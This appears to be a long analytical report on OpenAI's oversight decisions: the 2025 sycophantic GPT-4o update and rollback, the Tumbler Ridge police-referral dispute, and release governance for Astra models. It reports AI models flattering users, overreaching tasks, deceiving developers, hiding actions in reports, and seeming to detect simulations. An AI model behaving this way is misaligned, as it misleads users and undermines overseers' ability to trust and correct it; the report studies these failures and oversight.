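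OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first. OpenAI published its first post-mortem on Tuesday and its second on Friday 2 May. The first mitigation came about two days after the rollout of the update ended, and the full remedy about four days after. At the time, 500 million people used the product every week.

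The alert came from users rather than automated monitoring, much as it did from nurses in Michigan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

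### What the reviewers had in front of them

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving the new versions to small groups of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI launched the best performer, known internally as HH.

| Evidence before launch | What it covered | Result |
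|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, also questions about suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Good: users preferred HH and came back more often |
| Trials by expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
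| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | None |

Of these, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It had some tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

The accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the team identified sycophancy before launch, "felt off" understates what the company knew.

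OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that passage into a launch test. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022.

### How user approval got into the training

After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

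Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight approval gets:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The honest answer still scores higher when the weight rises from 20% to 40%, but at 50% the flattering answer does, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. This may be why changes that each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately produced a sycophantic model when combined. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

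### Why the numbers prevailed

OpenAI described its decision as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That framing made the testers' objections unlikely to prevail. Anyone in the company could compare the A/B figure with the last update's, but "felt off" has no measure of severity and no known rate of false alarms. People who work on tone all day probably dislike something about most updates, so a manager who always deferred to them would launch very few.

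So a general preference for measured evidence is reasonable, but these measurements didn't address the testers' objection. The testers thought the model was too eager for approval. The A/B test measured approval, so a more sycophantic model could be expected to do better on it, and the test would miss the same problem that the training had missed.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The number of users in the trial is not public, but at that rate a trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if the update had harmed all of them, the overall approval rate would barely have changed.

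Instead of launching or shelving the update, known as HH, OpenAI could have delayed it for a week or two to test it for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on sycophancy tests was already under way. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and compared HH's answers with those of the existing version. Users would have waited a little longer for better answers in science and coding.

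OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Both post-mortems use "we" and name no board, committee or officer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but no public account identifies who made the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever done so. It is not public whether the committee reviewed the April update, heard about the testers' warning or took part in the rollback.

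### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and in some cases offer volunteers an early "alpha" version. It would explain the known limitations of every update, however small, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback from users.

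The testing promise has the best public record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the published results came from the same scorer, they partly reflect the model's training to score well on it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

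In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance, which in May had still been a research topic with no part in launches. OpenAI published a new suite of alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In May 2025 OpenAI had not been using its deception tests to block launches,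 so the cancellation is good evidence that it kept the central promise.

It is weaker evidence about qualitative judgement. "Regressed" suggests that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests, and a failed test is easier to act on than a tester's unease. In April 2025, OpenAI had a model that scored well but behaved in ways experienced staff disliked, and there is no public case of it holding back a model for that reason. It is also unclear whether the alpha trials or the fuller notes on small updates ever became routine.

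The incentives didn't change much either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done well.

### Why rollback worked, and when it is harder

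OpenAI could roll back the update within days because it controlled the servers, still had the earlier version, and was withdrawing a version that users had known for less than a week. Its most vocal users wanted the update removed.

Sycophancy had built up over several updates, and withdrawing HH removed only its most conspicuous form. OpenAI restored a late-March update, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't attribute these cases to HH in particular, and at least one of the conversations began before HH launched.

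Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that the industry had judged new models by test scores and thought little about the work and companionship they might disrupt.

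On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after it first tried to do so. It said that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* pointed out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal. One user credited the model with talking him out of suicide, while another feared that removing it could lead to suicides. But a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were making their own replacements.

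The Decoder, again drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention this. An oversight body that wants to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons has to expect protests from people who haven't been told those reasons.

Software that depends on a model creates a different obstacle, because a business that has tuned its prompts and checks to one model must test them again on the next. OpenAI lets such customers keep using select older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers in the API, the channel through which outside programs call OpenAI's models.

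A developer cannot force a rollback once it has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model on their own machines. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so changing the version on its servers changed it for everyone in ChatGPT. If it had released HH's weights that Friday, it could have published a corrected version on Monday and urged people to switch, but people who liked the flattery could have kept using HH.

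## The Tumbler Ridge case: a flagged user and a disputed decision

In June 2025, about two months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI's staff disagreed again, this time over whether to tell the Canadian police about a user. The company's automated monitoring had flagged the user's ChatGPT account for violent content. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, the person who had used the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. Two of her relatives died at home, and six people died at the local secondary school. Those killed at the school were a 39-year-old teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 to 13, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. At least 25 other people were injured. The attacker then took her own life.

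### What OpenAI has confirmed

The public first learned of the internal debate from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the outline in a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the attack. Lawsuits have since made further claims, which McIntyre (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

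| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI considered telling the police, judged that the case fell short of its threshold, and banned the account | OpenAI confirms it |
| The user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days | Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal |
| About a dozen staff debated the case, and some urged leaders to alert the police | Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal |
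| Leaders made the final decision | Reporting by The Wall Street Journal |
| Two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities | Plaintiffs' claim, reported by McIntyre |

O'Leary's letter describes a review that did not identify "credible and imminent planning" and mentions no disagreement. If the newspaper's sources are right, that was the leaders' conclusion, and some of the people who had looked at the case disagreed.

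### How OpenAI reached its decision

The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. The ban settled the first question. On the second, OpenAI's standard was to refer a user to the police only if the case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so it is quite possible that nothing was imminent in June 2025 and that the leaders applied the threshold correctly. A test of imminence suits an emergency call but works poorly for someone who is becoming dangerous slowly, which is the kind of case where a warning would give the police the most time to act.

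The threshold concerned risk, but OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent *planning*, and a person can be a serious risk without typing out a plan. OpenAI later loosened its criteria on this point, which suggests that reviewers in June 2025 had been looking for something close to a plan.

It is less clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that human reviewers can refer cases to the police, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarised an earlier company statement in the same way. Yet the employees who wanted a referral in this case had to urge their leaders to make one. Perhaps reviewers can act alone on clear cases, while leaders decide contested ones. That would be a normal way to adjudicate, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper has said who the leaders were, whether they read the conversations themselves or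 a summary, or whether they wrote down their reasons. By contrast, when a panel of Meta's Oversight Board splits over a post, it has to publish the dissenting view.

The dissent at least reached people who could act on it. No public account mentions any further step after those people said no. An employee who still disagreed could have gone to the police on their own, but would presumably have had to disclose a user's private conversations without the company's permission.

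Users who think OpenAI was wrong to ban them can appeal, and the company reviews the decision, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Nobody can appeal against a decision not to call the police, because the people it might endanger don't know about it. Unlike a wrongful ban, a wrongful decision not to call therefore normally produces no complaint. An organisation can correct for this by reviewing these decisions automatically. For example, whenever a reviewer recommends a referral and a manager refuses, the case could go to an outside specialist within two days.

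OpenAI could have consulted outsiders in June 2025 without naming the user. A forensic psychologist could have read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement. The company could also have described the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in general terms and asked what the police would want to know. There is no sign that it did either.

The police had information that OpenAI's reviewers probably lacked. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral would have let the police consider that history together with the user's writing about shootings, which was more worrying in light of it. But the police had already intervened without preventing the attack, so nobody can say that a referral would have prevented it.

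### The second account and the days after the shooting

Banning the account did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary did not say when the user had opened the second account or what the user had written there, so it is unclear whether it contained a later, clearer warning.

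The second account weakens the case for treating a ban as a middle course between doing nothing and calling the police. A ban makes it harder to use ChatGPT to prepare for violence, but it doesn't address the danger the person poses. It also leaves the company unable to monitor that person's use of ChatGPT unless it detects that they have returned. If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, its reviewers could have reconsidered the case with more evidence.

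OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government has complained about the timing. According to *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in 2025, didn't alert police*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, the government says OpenAI met officials on 11 February, the day after the attack, without mentioning the flagged conversations, and didn't ask for an RCMP contact until the next day. OpenAI's representatives at the meeting may not yet have known of the link between the shooter and those conversations. But the company apparently had to ask for a contact even though it had been weighing referrals to the Canadian police since at least the previous summer.

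### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's revised criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

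In a letter written a little over two weeks after the attack, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen the criteria before 10 February. If the new criteria were already in force by then, a review of old cases that had narrowly missed the earlier threshold could have brought this one up again in time. O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

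Organisations that change a reference standard usually apply the new version only to new cases. This is reasonable when the old decisions are harmless, but not when a flagged user may still be dangerous. Reviewing a year of flags again could overwhelm any team, but the list of close calls would be much shorter, and a case that a dozen employees argued about belongs near the top of it.

By April 2026 OpenAI described a review process in stages. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The wording of the threshold for notifying the police has hardly changed, although the company now interprets it more loosely. The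 April statement doesn't identify who makes the final decision or what happens when reviewers disagree.

OpenAI first disclosed a figure for its law enforcement referrals on 30 October, reporting more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. It also does not appear to have published how long a review takes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year, so the company now refers urgent cases to the authorities far more often than they send it emergency requests.

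OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and banned from approaching his son. Rijo adds that the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the replies, it would be hard for investigators to tell whether the man was making plans or the chatbot was leading him on.

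The October announcement also covered measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but only if the family has linked their accounts. An alert is a gentler step than a police visit.

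OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it will choose which data to include. The most useful numbers would be how many cases reviewers escalated, how many of those OpenAI referred, how long each step took, and how often a manager overruled a reviewer who wanted a referral.

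Other developers have published less. In the article *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) counted two cases in six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user of its chatbot, Claude, to the police. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

### Governments and courts

The Canadian government questioned OpenAI's representatives in February. It also threatened to legislate unless the company made changes and reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to articles listed in The Logic's *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols*. The RCMP's investigation of the attack includes the attacker's online activity. OpenAI's promises to the ministers are voluntary, so for now the binding decisions are likely to come from an American court.

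Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits, all in California. In September 2026, people who were staff or students at the school filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). British Columbia then sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Including the local school district's claim, there were 41 suits by November.

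The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including this user. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. McIntyre reported that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books.

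The analogy with therapists is weaker than the plaintiffs need, because a therapist can ask the patient questions and has often known them for months, while OpenAI's reviewers were reading text from a stranger. But unlike most people who read a stranger's messages, OpenAI had a written policy for deciding when to call the police and staff whose job was to apply it.

If a court imposed a duty to warn, AI developers would probably report far more people, because a missed threat could cost them a large sum and a needless referral would cost them little. They might also monitor users less. OpenAI is in court partly because its software flagged the account and its employees read it, and a company that never monitored its users would have had nothing to report. A sensible duty would therefore have to cover monitoring as well as warning. If the court finds no duty, each company will keep setting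 its own threshold for reporting, and no outsider will be entitled to check how the company applies it.

### Whether the threshold should be lower

The first argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill children, while a needless police visit is merely unpleasant. People planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target and the date, so a company that waits for both will miss many of them. The police can also check things a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun.

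OpenAI's stated reasons against referring users to the police were privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a person and their family. Novelists and frightened teenagers also write about shootings, so a referral may send police to someone who poses no threat. Armed officers at the door can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes a similar OpenAI policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. People who fear a referral may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them have nobody else to talk to.

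The balance depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 100,000 accounts with violent content a year and that ten of those users later attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users referred to the police | 200 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Referrals for each attacker found | 50 | 714 | 1,600 |

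Finding each additional attacker requires 1,600 additional referrals. If the police can stop one in three of the attackers they hear about, the lower threshold prevents one more attack a year and produces 4,800 more referrals. If a false referral means only an awkward conversation with the police at the door, most people would probably say a company should accept this. If one in a thousand ended in a death, the extra referrals would cause about five deaths a year, which is more than most attacks cause. The police would also have 25 times as many reports to read, and might give each one less attention.

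Nobody has published real values for these numbers, so confident claims about the right threshold deserve suspicion. If expert reviewers could find the same seven attackers with 1,000 referrals, finding each extra attacker would require about 270 extra referrals instead of 1,600. The outside experts may therefore prove more valuable than the looser criteria, provided they are better at telling the cases apart.

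### Judging the decision without the outcome

It is hard to judge the June 2025 decision without thinking of the children who died the following February, but the people who made it did not know that would happen. That single terrible outcome doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable when the company made it. In the example above, 1,599 of every 1,600 extra referrals would concern someone who was never going to attack anybody.

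Whether the leaders should have made the referral depends on what the user wrote and how it compared with everything else the reviewers saw that month. The faults in the process are easier to judge, and they would have been faults even if the user had never hurt anyone. OpenAI seems to have had no outside opinion, no second route for staff who disagreed and no date for looking at the case again.

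In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had tried to keep thousands of messages sealed. Readers will already know about the shooting, so ambiguous lines will look like clear warnings. A fairer test would be to mix the conversations with those of other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content that summer, remove the names, and ask experts who don't recognise the case which ones they would have reported to the police.

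## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI

According to OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a new model. A board committee can stop a release, but releases don't need its approval, and outsiders don't know whether it has ever stopped one.

### How a release decision is made

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure, but only for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase a known risk, and a Critical threshold, for models that create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before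 releasing a model that reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical.

Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws. Safety staff run automated tests and send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI sets indicative scores for these tests in advance. The group either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a test in which human experts try to misuse the model.

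If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. According to the framework, the group will "strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

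The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Altman or his delegate makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can replace them, and appoints the chair, who has final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

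Only the three tracked abilities can trigger the procedure. Flattery is not one of them, so the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would not have triggered it. The committee's remit is wider. Its chair, Kolter, told O'Brien that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

### How the committee got its powers

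OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, earlier ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024 after a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the test to the *New York Times*.

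OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Still, the outcome may discourage other directors from overruling Altman.

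Since then, OpenAI's documents and agreements have described the power over releases in five different ways.

| Date | Document | Who can do what |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | Leadership decides; the board can reverse the decision |
| May 2024 | Announcement of the committee | The committee makes recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Announcement that the committee is independent | The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns |
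| April 2025 | Second version of the framework | The committee can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision |
| October 2025 | Memorandum with California's attorney general | The committee can halt a release, even of a model that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds |

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, the four directors leading it included Altman, the chief executive, and five heads of OpenAI's technical and policy teams also had seats. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on his own safety decisions. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a committee without him or the team heads. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general;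 and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. By then, the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model OpenAI was releasing that month.

The memorandum came a year later, when OpenAI needed regulators in California and Delaware to accept its new corporate structure. According to Stokel-Walker, it explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures and even to halt a release. This authority covers models that meet OpenAI's thresholds, so the committee can act without a failed test. If a committee with this power had heard the GPT-4o testers' concern that "it feels off," that would have been sufficient reason to delay the release.

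Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But OpenAI can rewrite its own framework at any time, whereas it would presumably need the attorney general's consent to change the memorandum.

### Whether the committee has the final say

Leadership makes the last required decision on every release, but the committee can choose to override it. Press accounts that give the committee the final say are therefore compatible with the framework, which assigns all final decisions to leadership.

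OpenAI's committee can override a decision to release a model, but its approval isn't required, so the model goes out if the committee does nothing. This matters when members are unsure, busy or divided. At Michigan Medicine, by contrast, a single member of the hospital's AI committee can keep a new tool out by objecting. The members of OpenAI's committee have other jobs, and in the autumn of 2026 the company was planning or making a major release about once a month, so doing nothing must often have been the easiest course.

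To stop a release, the committee also has to hear about a problem before the launch. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update in about a day, and a halt ordered after that would have been a rollback. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, which helps if the briefing comes early enough and covers the testers' concerns.

Requiring the committee's signature on every release would solve the problem of silence, but five part-time directors can't check a technical report hundreds of pages long. Their signature might give the report more authority than their reading justified, and Altman could cite the signature if something went wrong. A compromise would be to require approval only for models at the Critical threshold, of which there have been very few.

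### Clearing Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in Astra, its next major model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

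OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained on 18 August that the company had paused many of the jobs that used Astra until it could move them to stricter safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced cybersecurity features.

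OpenAI's 2025 framework had no finished standard for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. If it had not done that by August 2026, it wrote the standard and met it in about a month, while a finished product awaited release. An outside check is most useful in that situation, because the people who want the release are also deciding what standard the model must meet.

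OpenAI seemed to promise such a check in September 2024, when it announced a new framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches, which the committee would approve. But under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the text and leadership decides on them. Under a companion document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material updates of that document to the committee "for oversight", which is less than approval. So although the committee can stop a model that meets the standard, it's not clear that it can stop OpenAI from lowering the standard.

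The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if the same ability is freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI's leadership would be judging the risk while losing customers to that competitor.

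The published procedure called for the Safety Advisory Group to assess Astra's safeguards and for Altman or a delegate to accept the remaining risk. The committee's role in clearing the model does not appear to be public.

The evidence on whether the clearance was right is mixed. OpenAI's evaluations found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. In these simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

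The two sets of tests may have measured different things, and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on this, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. The results came out more than three weeks after the public began using Astra.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

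In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the server rejects its login. A lazy model gives up, while an overreaching one finds a colleague's password in an old file, uses it, and doesn't mention this in its report. Users want something between the two, and somebody at OpenAI had to decide how much overreach was too much. Jain's quoted statements include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short.

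Deception and overreach matter under the framework for a model with Astra's skills, although they are not among the three abilities the framework tracks. OpenAI has to show that a dangerous model won't cause severe harm of its own accord. It may argue, among other things, that the model reliably follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. If the model did badly on those points, OpenAI would have to rely on outside controls, such as monitoring the model and limiting what it can reach. OpenAI has not said whether it stopped GPT-6.1 for these reasons or others.

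It is also unclear who stopped it. The public explanation came from Jain, and Jackson writes only of OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision". Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, unless the committee stepped in. If leadership acted on its own staff's advice, that is good evidence that safety staff have influence. If the committee forced the decision, the formal check works even against leadership. Outsiders could not tell which of these happened, but they support different predictions about the next disagreement between Altman and the safety staff.

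The decision was commercially costly, whoever made it. OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference the next day, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits the company for accepting that cost, and argues that the decision was not a publicity stunt because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

OpenAI shelved one version but planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the large network that a developer trains first and then shapes into a product. Staff could therefore keep working with that base model. Jain acknowledged that development has to be safe "in the company" as well as after a release. The framework covers systems that only OpenAI's staff use, if those systems can act on their own and are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

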